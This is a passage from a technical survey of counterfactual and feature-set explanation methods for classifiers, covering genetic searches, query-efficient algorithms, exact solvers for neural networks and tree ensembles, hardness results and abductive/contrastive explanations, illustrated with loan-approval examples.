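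It does so with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered records, mixes the features of pairs of records, and makes random changes to the results. The algorithm favours undominated candidates and, among those, candidates that differ from the rest. Features with more influence on the prediction are more likely to start with a changed value, and the algorithm occasionally resets features to their original values to limit the number of changes. In the benchmark, each search ran 20 candidates for 175 generations, or about 3,500 evaluations.

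MOC needs training data and predicted probabilities. If the model returned only a class, every refused candidate would have the same gap to the target, so the search could not rank them by how close they were to approval.

Dandl and colleagues demonstrated MOC on a 22-year-old woman to whom the model gave a 0.41 probability of being a good credit risk. The search returned 136 candidates, but only 82 reached the required 0.5. The others remained because of how dominance is defined. Leaving her application unchanged gives zero distance and zero changed features, so no valid counterfactual can dominate it. The same is true of a tiny change that raises her probability to 0.42. They penalised candidates below 0.5 to make them less likely to survive, but many still did.

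*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* keeps most of MOC's code but compares candidates on validity first. It moves to the next objective only if the two candidates differ in validity by less than a small tolerance. Across five data sets and three types of model, this gave clearly better validity than MOC and similar results on the other objectives. The search returns one counterfactual, so the user doesn't have to choose among dozens but also can't see the trade-offs between objectives. The paper also proposes checking whether a counterfactual stays valid when the person overshoots it, which would reveal the problem in the earlier island example.

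MOC's measure of realism can also fail. For a woman with a predicted diabetes risk of 0.89, two of the six counterfactuals that Dandl and colleagues print lower her blood glucose from 120 to about 3, a level nobody could survive. The measure is the distance to the nearest training example, averaged over eight features, so one impossible value adds little to it. Restricting glucose to its observed range would not exclude these values either, because the data set records some missing readings as 0.

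On ten data sets, MOC's candidates dominated all of DiCE's valid counterfactuals. They did less well against the integer program of Ustun and colleagues, which often produced counterfactuals closer to the factual input. *P²CE* (2026) compared its search with MAPOCAM, a method that guarantees undominated results. MAPOCAM found a better range of compromises, but it took much longer and produced more outliers.

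### How few queries are enough?

None of these searches is guaranteed to find the sparsest counterfactual. The obvious way to find it is to test every change to one feature, then every pair of changes, and so on. With 1,000 yes/no features and a counterfactual that requires three changes, this can take nearly 167 million queries.

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, prove that far fewer are enough if the model is monotone, which means that raising a given feature can only ever push the output in one direction. Their algorithm needs

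S^O(Δ) · log d

queries, where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest number of changes that flips the class. S is the model's sensitivity. To calculate it, count how many features of an input could each flip the class alone, and take the largest count over all possible inputs. With yes/no features, the algorithm returns all the sparsest counterfactuals with high probability. With other features, it returns the sets of features they change.

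The O leaves a constant in the exponent unspecified, so the formula does not give an actual number of queries, but it does show how the bound grows. If the number of features doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and S and Δ stay the same, the bound rises by about 10%, while the brute-force search for three changes takes eight times as long.

The algorithm treats the model as a decision tree, a series of questions about single features that ends in a class. Suppose the path for the applicant's record has ten questions and ends in "refuse". Changing a feature outside those ten leaves the path unchanged, so a one-feature counterfactual must change one of the ten. To find two-feature counterfactuals, the algorithm follows the new path after each first change and tries changing the features on that path. If no path has more than ten questions, searching up to three changes requires at most 10 + 100 + 1,000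 = 1,110 altered records. The whole tree may be enormous, but the algorithm queries the model to work out only the parts it needs. Blanc and colleagues use monotonicity to show that an exact tree exists whose depth depends on S and not on d.

They also prove that no algorithm can do much better for every monotone model, and that searches that change one feature at a time can do much worse. Suppose only one of 1,000 features matters, and switching it from 0 to 1 leads to approval. Starting from all zeros, a search can switch on 500 features at once. If the model's output is "approve", the important feature is among those 500; otherwise it is among the rest. Repeatedly halving the group that contains the feature identifies it in about ten queries. A search in which each query differs from an earlier one by a single feature may need hundreds.

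These guarantees have limits. If a bank's model refuses anyone with even one of 1,000 warning signs, its sensitivity is 1,000, and the bound is no better than brute force. Many models are not monotone, such as the one that would approve our applicant for either a shorter or a longer loan. The theory also doesn't account for the size of the changes.

### Modelling the boundary

*ACE* reduces the number of queries needed for more general models, but doesn't guarantee the sparsest answer. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the probability of approval at untested inputs and the uncertainty of each estimate. *ACE* usually starts with 30 queries, then chooses each new one by expected improvement, the average amount by which the new point is predicted to beat the best one so far.

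The objective adds distance, a sparsity term and a growing penalty for being far from an estimated probability of 0.5. At the end, the program evaluates the Gaussian process at 8,000 points, without querying the real model, and picks the nearest point that seems to lie on the boundary. The program needs only the class from the real model, but it also uses existing data to recognise and reject outliers.

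In one test, each method explained 100 random inputs per data set, with a random forest as the classifier. BayCon, a 2022 method, also builds a substitute model to guide its search. The table gives the average number of queries, followed by the average ℓ2 distance in standard deviations:

| Data | ACE | BayCon | MOC | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 72; 2.46 | 1,239; 2.04 | 1,753; 2.09 | 27,463; 3.20 |
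| Breast cancer | 67; 2.45 | 2,045; 2.42 | 890; 3.36 | 36,803; 2.62 |
| Software defects | 57; 4.05 | 3,730; 2.57 | 1,104; 11.87 | 79,763; 9.59 |
| Blood donation | 63; 1.83 | 1,091; 0.82 | 504; 1.80 | 30,633; 0.65 |

ACE used 17 to 65 times fewer queries than BayCon. Its counterfactuals were about as close as BayCon's on the breast cancer data but more than twice as far away on the blood donation data. The trade-off was clearer in a separate test on a single diabetes record. ACE needed 71 queries and Growing Spheres needed 28,013, but the average distance in the original units was 34.1 for ACE and 5.5 for Growing Spheres. The paper calls the Growing Spheres distance "slightly better", which understates a roughly sixfold difference. The paper's overall score also gives the number of queries the largest weight, 35%, so ACE's high ranking partly reflects that choice. For a bank that runs its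 own model, a few thousand queries may not matter, and a closer counterfactual is probably worth the extra queries.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models* (Spooner, Long and colleagues, 2021) used Bayesian optimisation to find counterfactuals with few queries before *ACE*, which presents itself as the first Bayesian method designed to do so. The earlier paper worked with numerical predictions and showed that the choice of what the Gaussian process estimates affects the search. Suppose we want a prediction of 1, and the model returns 0 for one input and 2 for another. If the model is continuous, some input between the two must give 1. A Gaussian process that estimates the prediction itself will direct the search there. One that estimates only how well each input meets the goal is given two poor scores, which don't indicate that the target lies between them. In a small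 test with two features, estimating the prediction led to the target region after seven or eight queries, while the search based on scores was still not converging after eight.

### Removing words from a text

Text is harder to search because there is nothing halfway between two words. In 2014, David Martens and Foster Provost avoided the problem by only removing words. Their method searches for a small set of words whose removal changes the class the classifier assigns to the document.

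Suppose a spam filter gives "prize" 4 points, "free" 3, "claim" 1 and other words 0, and blocks any message with at least 4 points. The message "Claim your free prize before Friday" scores 8. The search first tries removing each of the six words on its own. Removing "prize" lowers the score the most, but only to 4, so the filter still blocks the message. The search keeps that removal and tries the other five words. Removing "free" as well lowers the score to 1. The explanation is that the filter would have let the message through without "prize" and "free". The search took 11 queries. Removing "prize" and "claim" would also have worked, so the explanation is not unique.

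Brughmans and colleagues note that NICE's sparsity version uses the same rule for choosing the next change. In their comparison, SEDC is the version of Martens and Provost's method for tables. It always succeeded for one of the two classes, because in the worst case it replaces every value in the record with an average or most common value, and the model must put the resulting record in some class. With text, the worst case is an empty document. If the spam filter lets empty messages through, removing words can always explain why it blocked a message, but may not explain why it let one through, because that could require adding a word.

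### Edits written by language models

Removing words also produces odd sentences. If a classifier rates "The delivery was late but the staff were kind" as positive, deleting "kind" leaves a fragment, while replacing it with "rude" gives a natural counterfactual. But there are too many replacements to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word message has about a million one-word replacements and 475 billion two-word ones.

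A language model can narrow the choice by proposing a few fluent rewrites, which the program submits to the classifier. The program can then remove any unnecessary changes from the rewrites.

When the classifier is a language model, a user can ask it what change to the input would make it give a different answer. The model then writes a counterfactual without testing it. The user can check the counterfactual by submitting the new text in a fresh conversation, where the model's context does not include the intended answer.

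Harry Mayne and colleagues studied such counterfactuals in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). The language models they tested usually wrote valid ones, but changed the input far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little to alter the prediction. This happened with several models and data sets, though newer models may do better.

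For someone seeking a loan, an edit that is too small is worse than one that is too large, because they might save the suggested amount and be refused again. An edit that is too large still leads to approval, and a program can often shrink it with a few more queries.

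## Exact solvers and computational limits

An exact solver usually takes longer than a heuristic, because it also has to prove that its counterfactual is the nearest. Researchers have shown that, for some types of model, probably no method can always do this quickly.

### What a certificate proves

If a solver certifies a counterfactual that changes our applicant's record by $10,000 in total, the bank would refuse every permitted record that requires a smaller change. An unfinished proof can also be useful. If the solver has found a counterfactual at $10,000 and ruled out any below $9,500, the applicant knows that the change is at most about 5% larger than necessary.

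An exact solver's proof that no closer counterfactual exists applies only to one version of the model, one distance measure and one set of permitted inputs. It doesn't show that the counterfactual is realistic, or that it is the only one at that distance. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) gives an example from breast cancer data, in which doctors score nine properties of a cell sample from 1 to 10. Two exact methods searched for the smallest change that would make a random forest classify a benign sample as malignant. Both found a total change of 8 points, but one spread it over five properties and the other over four.

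An exact solver also needs access to the model's internals, such as the weights of a neural network or the thresholds of a decision tree. If we can only submit records and read the decisions, we can't rule out that an untested record between two refused ones would be approved, unless we can assume something about the model, such as that it is monotone. A bank or an auditor with a copy of the model can therefore run an exact solver, but an applicant cannot.

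### MACE and repeated yes/no questions

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) introduces MACE, a method that translates the model into a logical formula and turns the search into a series of yes/no questions. For a decision tree, the formula lists the conditions that lead to each leaf and the class assigned there. For a neural network, it describes the calculation at each unit. MACE is "model-agnostic" in that it can handle many types of model, but it needs the model's code.

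MACE passes the formula to a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. It scales distances to lie between 0 and 1, then asks whether any permitted input within a distance of 0.5 belongs to the target class. Each answer halves the range in which the nearest counterfactual can lie. If that counterfactual is at 0.3, the search begins like this:

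| Is there one within... | Answer | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | no | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | yes | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | yes | 0.25 to 0.3125 |

The solver returns a counterfactual when the answer is "yes" and a proof that none exists within the tested distance when it is "no". Ten queries narrow the range of possible minimum distances to less than 0.001, and 17 narrow it to less than 0.00001.

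A tolerance of 0.001 can still be too loose, because the nearest counterfactual may be closer than that. Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on credit data against a method that returns the nearest training record in the target class. For a decision tree and the ℓ1 distance, MACE's counterfactuals were on average 66% closer than that method's with a tolerance of 0.001, and 96% closer with a tolerance of 0.00001. The looser setting had evidently left many of them several times farther away than necessary. Under ℓ0, distances change in steps, so with 14 features any tolerance below 1/14 gives the exact answer.

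Near-exact distances can also show how much a model relies on a particular feature. For a random forest trained on the Adult income data, 20.4% of MACE's ℓ1 counterfactuals changed the person's age. When Karimi and colleagues prohibited changes to age, the distance for those people roughly doubled on average. Since MACE's distances are close to the optimum, this increase must come mainly from the forest's reliance on age, not from a poor search. The increase was 246% with the nearest-record method, but that figure also depends on which people are in the data.

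The drawback is speed. Under the stricter tolerance and the ℓ1 distance, MACE took an average of 85 seconds per counterfactual for the Adult forest. For a neural network with only two hidden layers of ten units, the average was more than 12 hours, according to the paper's table of running times. (Its text gives three hours as the upper end for such networks.)

### Encoding a ReLU unit

Another approach is to write the network as a mixed-integer program, the kind of problem that Ustun and colleagues used for linear classifiers. The difficulty is the ReLU unit. It calculates a weighted sum z and outputs a, which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This rule has a kink, so no single linear equation describes it. But if z always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, four linear constraints and a variable s that is either 0 or 1 are enough:

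- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ U·s
- a ≤ z − L(1 − s)

If s is 1, the second and fourth constraints force a to equal z, and the first rules out a negative z. If s is 0, the first and third force a to equal 0, and the second rules out a positive z.

Suppose z = 3δ − 6, where δ is the change to one feature and ranges from 0 to 3, so L = −6 and U = 3. At δ = 1, z is −3. Setting s = 1 would require a to be at most −3 and at least 0, which is impossible, so s must be 0 and the output is 0. At δ = 2.5, z is 1.5. Setting s = 0 would require a to be at most 0 and at least 1.5, which is impossible, so s must be 1 and the output is 1.5, as required.

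If the bank approves when a is at least 1.5, the nearest counterfactual is at δ = 2.5. To prove this, a solver first lets s take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy. The constraints then allow a to be as large as δ, so the smallest δ that satisfies them is 1.5. This proves that no δ below 1.5 can work, although 1.5 itself is not a counterfactual because the unit's actual output there is 0. The solver then tries s = 0 and s = 1, the only two values s can actually take. The first has no solution and the second gives a smallest δ of 2.5, which proves that 2.5 is the minimum.

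This procedure is called branch and bound. In a larger network, the solver keeps splitting the problem by fixing one unit at a time, and drops a branch once its lower bound is no better than the best counterfactual found so far.

The relaxed problem gives a much better lower bound when L and U are tight. L = −60 and U = 30 would also be correct in this example, but the relaxed problem would then allow an output of up to δ + 18, so even δ = 0 would seem acceptable and the first lower bound would be 0 instead of 1.5. A solver can get tighter limits from the permitted ranges of the inputs. If these limits show that z is never negative or never positive, the unit doesn't need a variable s.

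Each remaining unit can double the number of cases, so 20 units have about a million on/off patterns and 100 have about 10³⁰. This growth probably explains why the exact solvers that Pal and colleagues used to check DASH finished far less often on eight-layer networks than on two-layer ones.

### Choosing one leaf per tree

A random forest or other tree ensemble requires a different encoding. Suppose a bank uses three small trees and approves an applicant if at least two of them lead to "approve". Each tree has one leaf that approves:

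| Tree | Conditions for approval |
|---|---|
| 1 | income above $52,000 |
| 2 | balance above $9,000 |
| 3 | income at most $51,000 and balance above $6,000 |

Our applicant, with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000, gets "refuse" from all three trees. She could satisfy trees 1 and 2 by raising her income by just over $2,000 and her balance by just over $5,000. No income satisfies both trees 1 and 3. To satisfy trees 2 and 3, she only has to raise her balance by just over $5,000, so this is the nearest counterfactual.

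The solver must choose one leaf from each tree so that a single record can reach all of them, the ensemble returns the target class, and the distance is as small as possible. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, point out that this reformulation is exact. The forest treats balances of $7,000 and $8,000 identically because no threshold lies between them. With two thresholds for each feature, the example has only nine boxes.

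Real ensembles are much larger. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each have about 10¹⁵⁰ combinations of leaves. Most of these combinations are impossible, as with trees 1 and 3 above, but the solver has to rule them out in large groups.

### OCEAN, MaxSAT and CPCF

*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) introduced OCEAN, a mixed-integer program that needs one binary variable for each level of a tree, where earlier programs needed one for every leaf. The variable determines whether the record goes left or right at that level, so a tree with 32 leaves and five levels needs five of them. Other variables describe the path as a flow that starts with a value of 1 at the top and divides at each split. These variables are continuous, but the constraints force the whole flow into a single leaf.

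A 2025 method by Alesya Raevskaya and Tuomo Lehtonen uses maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT, in which every variable is either true or false. Some statements must hold, such as "exactly one leaf of tree 1 applies". The solver may break others at a cost, and it minimises the total. In our example, the breakable statements and their costs would be:

- income is at most $51,000 (cost 1,000)
- income is at most $52,000 (cost 1,000)
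- balance is at most $6,000 (cost 2,000)
- balance is at most $9,000 (cost 3,000)

Raising the balance above $9,000 breaks the last two, for a total of 5,000, which is exactly the ℓ1 distance to the threshold.

CPCF, introduced by Khouna, Emine and colleagues, uses constraint programming. Each numerical feature has a variable for the interval it falls in, and the solver repeatedly removes options that can no longer be part of a solution. For example, if it tries the approving leaf of tree 3, it can remove all incomes above $51,000. This rules out approval by tree 1, so tree 2 must approve and the balance must be above $9,000, which leaves no further choices to make. CPCF looks up the distance to each interval in a list, so switching from ℓ1 to ℓ2 only changes the numbers in the list, whereas OCEAN then has to solve a harder, quadratic program.

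### The comparison on ten data sets

Khouna and colleagues compared these three methods and MACE on ten data sets and three types of ensemble. In a hard-voting forest, each tree contributes one vote. In a soft-voting forest, each leaf gives a probability for every class, and the forest averages these probabilities across its trees. XGBoost builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors and adds up their scores. The standard ensemble had 100 trees with up to five levels. The researchers ran 2,500 searches for each type of ensemble, each limited to 900 seconds.

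MaxSAT was the fastest method for hard-voting forests, where the solver only has to count votes. CPCF was the fastest for soft-voting forests and XGBoost, where MaxSAT did badly because it has to translate sums of decimal scores into a very large number of true/false statements. MACE was much slower than the best methods on both kinds of forest, and it cannot handle XGBoost.

These are the median times for soft-voting forests on six of the data sets, in seconds, including the time to set up the problem:

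| Data | Features | CPCF | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student performance | 30 | 1.43 | 5.82 |
| Seeds | 7 | 1.62 | 20.19 |
| COMPAS | 5 | 2.02 | 11.96 |
| Adult | 11 | 4.62 | 10.31 |
| Online news | 47 | 6.28 | 41.88 |
| Spam | 57 | 11.58 | 61.92 |

CPCF was between 2 and 12 times as fast as OCEAN on all ten data sets. However, much of the difference was setup time, and without it the two methods took about the same time. OCEAN could therefore still be a good choice for a bank that sets up the problem once and reuses it for thousands of applicants.

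The setup time may also help explain why OCEAN looks slower here than in Parmentier and Vidal's tests, where it averaged 0.5 to 3 seconds on forests of the same size. Khouna and colleagues note that earlier papers usually left the setup time out. Khouna and colleagues also gave OCEAN stricter numerical tolerances, to keep rounding errors from producing counterfactuals that fail on the real forest.

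Before proving optimality, CPCF and OCEAN both report the best counterfactual found so far and a lower bound on the optimal distance. A bank could therefore stop the search after a few seconds and tell the applicant how far from optimal the result might be. CPCF generally found good counterfactuals sooner than OCEAN, especially for random forests. MACE's series of questions also produces intermediate counterfactuals, but the comparison did not track them.

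For ensembles of up to 500 trees or eight levels, CPCF scaled much better than OCEAN on soft-voting forests and XGBoost. MaxSAT was fastest on hard-voting forests over much of the range, though CPCF scaled better with the number of trees.

Some caution is appropriate because Vidal helped develop both OCEAN and CPCF. The original MaxSAT method handled only hard voting, so Khouna and colleagues wrote the versions for the other ensembles themselves, and a better encoding might perform better. MaxSAT's advantage may also matter less in practice because forests from the popular scikit-learn library use soft voting. The Python library ocean-py has an option for hard voting, described in its documentation, *Weighted MaxSAT Backend*.

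### How far heuristics overshoot

Khouna and colleagues justify the extra computation by noting that heuristics for tree ensembles can overshoot the optimal distance by more than ten times. The clearest evidence is Parmentier and Vidal's test of Feature Tweaking, a heuristic that looks for a different path through one tree at a time. They added up the ℓ1 distances for 20 people per data set and divided by the optimal total:

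| Data | Feature Tweaking's distance ÷ optimum |
|---|---|
| Online news | 31.7 |
| Adult | 15.9 |
| Credit card | 10.2 |
| German credit | 4.8 |
| COMPAS | 4.5 |
| Phishing | 1.4 |

Feature Tweaking found no valid counterfactual on two other data sets, and it was slower than OCEAN on every data set in the table.

Other heuristics overshoot by less. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's method in *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests* searches only the boxes that contain real data points. In the *Counterfactual Maps* experiments, it always found a valid counterfactual, at an average distance of 1.1 to 3.4 times the optimum. When DiCE found one, its average distance was 1.0 to 4.8 times the optimum. The tenfold overshoot is therefore possible but not typical. For neural networks, DASH usually came within 5% of the certified optimum.

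### Preparing the answers in advance

OCEAN, MaxSAT and CPCF all run a new search for each applicant. *Counterfactual Maps* describes a method that does most of the work beforehand. The method converts the forest into an equivalent list of boxes, each with one class, and groups nearby boxes inside larger ones. To explain a decision, the program first calculates the distance to the large boxes. If a large box is farther away than the best counterfactual so far, the program skips everything inside it. The result is still a certified optimum, because nothing inside that box can be closer than the box itself.

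On diabetes data, with a soft-voting forest of 100 trees, the preparation took about eight minutes. The program then found 1,000 optimal counterfactuals in 32 seconds, while OCEAN took almost 12 hours. On the COMPAS data, the preparation took 0.2 seconds.

But the list of boxes can become very long. The index for the diabetes data needed more than 3 gigabytes of memory, even though the data have only eight features. In the worst case, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the depth of the ensemble, so this approach is best suited to models with few features and many decisions to explain.

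### Which models are easy to explain?

The time a solver needs depends on the type of model and the programmer's skill. Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class P contains all yes/no problems of this kind.

A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer is easy to check given the right evidence. "Is there a counterfactual within a distance of 5?" is normally such a problem, because we can check a proposed counterfactual by running the model and measuring the distance. A "no" answer may have no short proof, which is why certifying an optimum can take so long.

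The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most researchers believe they are different. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

Artelt and colleagues collected the known results for finding the nearest counterfactual, most of which assume yes/no features:

| Model | Difficulty |
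|---|---|
| Single perceptron (a linear classifier) | polynomial time |
| Single decision tree | polynomial time |
| Monotonic model | polynomial time |
| ReLU network | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of perceptrons | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of ReLU networks | NP-complete |
| Additive tree ensemble | NP-hard |

The nearest counterfactual for a single decision tree is easy to find, because a program can measure the distance to each leaf in the target class and pick the closest. For a perceptron with binary features, it can change features one at a time, starting with those that move the score most toward the target class, until the class flips. Neither method works for a tree ensemble, because the best leaf in one tree may be incompatible with the leaves needed in the others.

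For monotonic models, undoing changes one at a time is an easy way to find a counterfactual with no superfluous changes, but finding the one with the fewest changes can be hard. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has at least one document from each of 50 overlapping lists. The model is monotonic because an extra document never turns an approval into a rejection. But finding the smallest set of documents that includes at least one from every list is the hitting set problem, which is well known to be NP-hard.

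The choice of distance can also affect how hard it is to find the nearest counterfactual. Artelt and colleagues list results for k-nearest-neighbour models, which classify an input using the most similar training examples. With continuous features, this problem is NP-complete under ℓ1 but can be solved in polynomial time under ℓ2.

### Why even a rough approximation can be hard

For some NP-hard problems, a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution whose objective value is at most, say, twice the optimum. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no such guarantee is possible for the penalised form of the counterfactual problem, even if the permitted factor is 2 raised to any polynomial in the size of the model. With n as the number of nodes, a factor of 2ⁿ is already about 10³⁰ for a model with 100 nodes. The theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, additive tree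 ensembles and k-nearest-neighbour models.

The proof turns an NP-complete logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a model. The puzzle is to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every rule in a list holds. A typical rule is "A is false, or B is true, or C is false".

The tree version of the proof uses one tree per rule. Each tree outputs 0 if its rule holds and a huge number if not. The ensemble averages the trees, so its output is 0 only if the puzzle is solved. We start with every variable set to "false" and ask for a counterfactual with a target output of 0. The penalised objective is the squared output plus the number of changed variables.

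Suppose the puzzle has ten variables and an algorithm guarantees a result within 1,000 times the optimum. If the puzzle has a solution, the best objective value is at most 10, because we never need to change more than ten variables. The algorithm must then return an input with a value of at most 10,000. We can make the trees' numbers so large that the output is at least 101 whenever any rule fails, which makes the objective value at least 101², or 10,201. The algorithm must therefore return an input that satisfies every rule, and that input solves the puzzle.

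Even if the algorithm guaranteed only a much looser approximation factor, we could compensate by putting larger numbers in the trees. Each number would be only a few digits longer, so the model would still be small enough to build quickly. A fast approximation algorithm would therefore give us a fast way to solve 3-SAT, and P would equal NP.

The theorem describes the worst case, and a forest trained on loan records may have little in common with one built from a logic puzzle. Although the problem is NP-hard, CPCF and OCEAN both certified the optimum within 900 seconds in more than 99% of searches on the standard ensembles in the comparison above. The theorem also assumes yes/no inputs, and Artelt and colleagues say the difficulty for continuous features is still largely unexplored.

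The enormous factor also depends on the penalised form, because it comes from the penalty for missing the target rather than from the distance. The hard part of the puzzle is finding any valid input, and a bank usually has plenty of those in its records of approved customers. With 20 yes/no features, an approved customer's record differs from the applicant's in at most 20 features, and the nearest counterfactual differs in at least one. The bank can therefore look up any approved record and be sure that it requires at most 20 times the optimal number of changes.

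Fast algorithms are still limited in how closely they can approximate the distance itself. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Lily Weng and colleagues that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks under ℓ1 can guarantee an approximation factor much better than the natural logarithm of the number of neurons, which is about 7 for a network with 1,000 neurons.

### Does the counterfactual have to be optimal?

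Artelt and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to stop looking for the closest counterfactual and accept one with "reasonable properties". They point out that heuristics often get stuck in local minima but still produce useful explanations. They would like more research on average cases, where the problem may be much easier than the theorems imply. They accept that some applications might need exact answers, in which case developers may have to avoid certain types of model.

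Parmentier and Vidal take the opposite view and argue that optimal counterfactuals should gradually become a requirement for transparency and trustworthiness. A heuristic may give the same person different advice depending on where the search starts, and may recommend far larger changes than some people need. They say that an optimal counterfactual depends only on its mathematical definition. This is true of the optimal distance, but the breast cancer example shows that two exact methods can give different advice when several counterfactuals tie for that distance.

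The usefulness of an optimal counterfactual also depends on the distance and constraints used to define it. In Parmentier and Vidal's test on credit card data, none of the 20 optimal counterfactuals passed a check for realism until they added the check as a constraint. Most distances only roughly measure how hard a change is, so an applicant has little reason to care if her counterfactual is 3% farther away than the optimum. A large gap does matter, for example if the bank tells her to save $50,000 when $5,000 would be enough.

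For tree ensembles of the sizes tested, a certified answer usually takes seconds, so a bank has little reason to use an uncertified one. For large neural networks, it may have to use a good heuristic. A certificate is most valuable when someone wants to draw conclusions from the distances. If an auditor finds that refused women are farther from approval than refused men, the bank could blame a heuristic search that happened to do worse for women, but it could not do so if the distances were certified.

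## Smallest sets of features that fix or flip a prediction

Some sparse explanations name features without giving new values for them. They list the features whose current values guarantee a decision, or the features that could reverse it if changed. Like exact solvers, the methods that find these explanations usually need access to the model's internals.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

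Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's income is high and either her savings are high or her debt is low. Maria has a low income, low savings and high debt, so the bank refuses her.

An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Dropping any feature from the set would break the guarantee. Maria's refusal has two abductive explanations. One is {income}, because the bank never approves anyone with a low income. The other is {savings, debt}, because low savings and high debt rule out approval at any income.

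A contrastive explanation is a set of features, none of them superfluous, that can flip the prediction if they are free to vary while the others keep their values. Maria has two of these as well, {income, savings} and {income, debt}.

With x, x′ and f as before, the two conditions for a set of features S are:

- S guarantees the prediction if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on S.
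- S can flip the prediction if f(x′) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x′ that agrees with x outside S.

A contrastive explanation is clear enough when every feature has only two values. But if Maria's debt were an amount in dollars, she would not learn how much to pay off. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Leila Amgoud and Martin Cooper object that contrastive explanations are "of no use to a human user" in such cases.

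Contrastive explanations can help someone who is checking a model. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) trained a tree ensemble to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real 6, many of the contrastive explanations were single pixels at the edge of the image. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels there, and the ensemble had learned to rely on them instead of on the digit itself.

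### Hitting-set duality

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues also proved that the abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa, so either complete collection determines the other. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection, and it is minimal if dropping any member would leave some set without one.

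In Maria's case, income belongs to both {income, savings} and {income, debt}, so {income} is a minimal hitting set. The only other one is {savings, debt}, because savings belongs to the first set and debt to the second. These are her two abductive explanations.

Suppose we fix some of Maria's features but leave income and savings free. Both can then become high, which leads to approval. A set that guarantees refusal must therefore include income or savings and, by the same argument, income or debt. Conversely, if we fix at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, the remaining features cannot flip the decision. The proof builds on Raymond Reiter's 1980s theorem on diagnosing faults.

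The duality also shows which features matter to a decision. Tom has a high income, low savings and high debt, and the bank refuses him too. His only abductive explanation is {savings, debt}, and his contrastive explanations are {savings} and {debt}. A feature that can on its own flip the decision belongs to every abductive explanation, as savings and debt do here. Tom's income appears in neither kind of explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that any feature is in some abductive explanation exactly when it is in some contrastive one.

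The duality does not apply to contrastive explanations for a single target class. If the bank could also refer applications to a manager, an abductive explanation of a refusal would have to rule out both approval and referral, but a list of ways to get approved would leave out the ways to get referred.

### Irreducible sets and smallest sets

Maria's explanation {savings, debt} is irreducible, since neither feature is enough alone, but {income} is smaller. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) gives one algorithm for finding an irreducible set and another for finding a smallest set.

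To find an irreducible set, the program starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time. Each time, it uses a solver to check whether the prediction could now change. If so, it fixes that feature again. The order can affect which set it finds. If it tests Maria's income first, it can leave income free because her savings and debt still guarantee refusal, but it must then keep both. If it tests savings and debt first, it can free both and ends with {income}. Either order takes one solver check per feature. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) builds on this procedure for neural networks.

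To find the smallest set, the program uses hitting sets:

1. It fixes nothing, and the solver finds an approved record with high income and high savings. The answer must therefore include income or savings.
2. It tries {savings}. The solver finds an approved record with high income and low debt, so the answer must also include income or debt.
3. The smallest set that meets both conditions is {income}. The solver proves that it guarantees refusal, and the search ends.

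With many features, this can take exponentially many questions, and the problem belongs to a class that most researchers believe is harder than NP.

A single prediction can have many irreducible explanations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues listed all of them for tree ensembles on six data sets. A German credit record had 59 abductive and 67 contrastive explanations on average, so a bank that shows an applicant only one is often choosing from dozens. Finding all of a record's explanations took about 17 seconds on this data set and an average of 3 seconds or less on the others. The contrastive explanations were usually smaller than the abductive ones, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features depending on the data set.

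### Guaranteeing the flip for a region

An ordinary counterfactual covers only one altered record. Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) propose conjunctive counterfactuals, which guarantee the new class for every record in a region.

A program first finds a contrastive explanation, such as {savings} for Tom, and a counterfactual that changes only those features. It then looks for an abductive explanation of the counterfactual's approval. Income has to stay fixed, because the loan could be refused if income varied. Debt can vary, since high income and high savings are enough for approval. Tom learns that with high savings he would get the loan whatever his debt, as long as his income stays high.

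The second step never needs to test the changed features. If the approval did not depend on one of them, restoring its original value would still leave a counterfactual, so the contrastive explanation would have included an unnecessary feature.

The guarantee holds for any values of the free features, but only if the changed features have exactly the stated values. In the earlier example with a small island of approvals, it could cover an income of $53,000 at any age, but the applicant would not learn from it that the bank refuses people with $55,000. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces exact values with sets of values in abductive and contrastive explanations, and shows that the duality still holds. Extending conjunctive counterfactuals in the same way might solve this problem.

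### Results on 3,755 predictions

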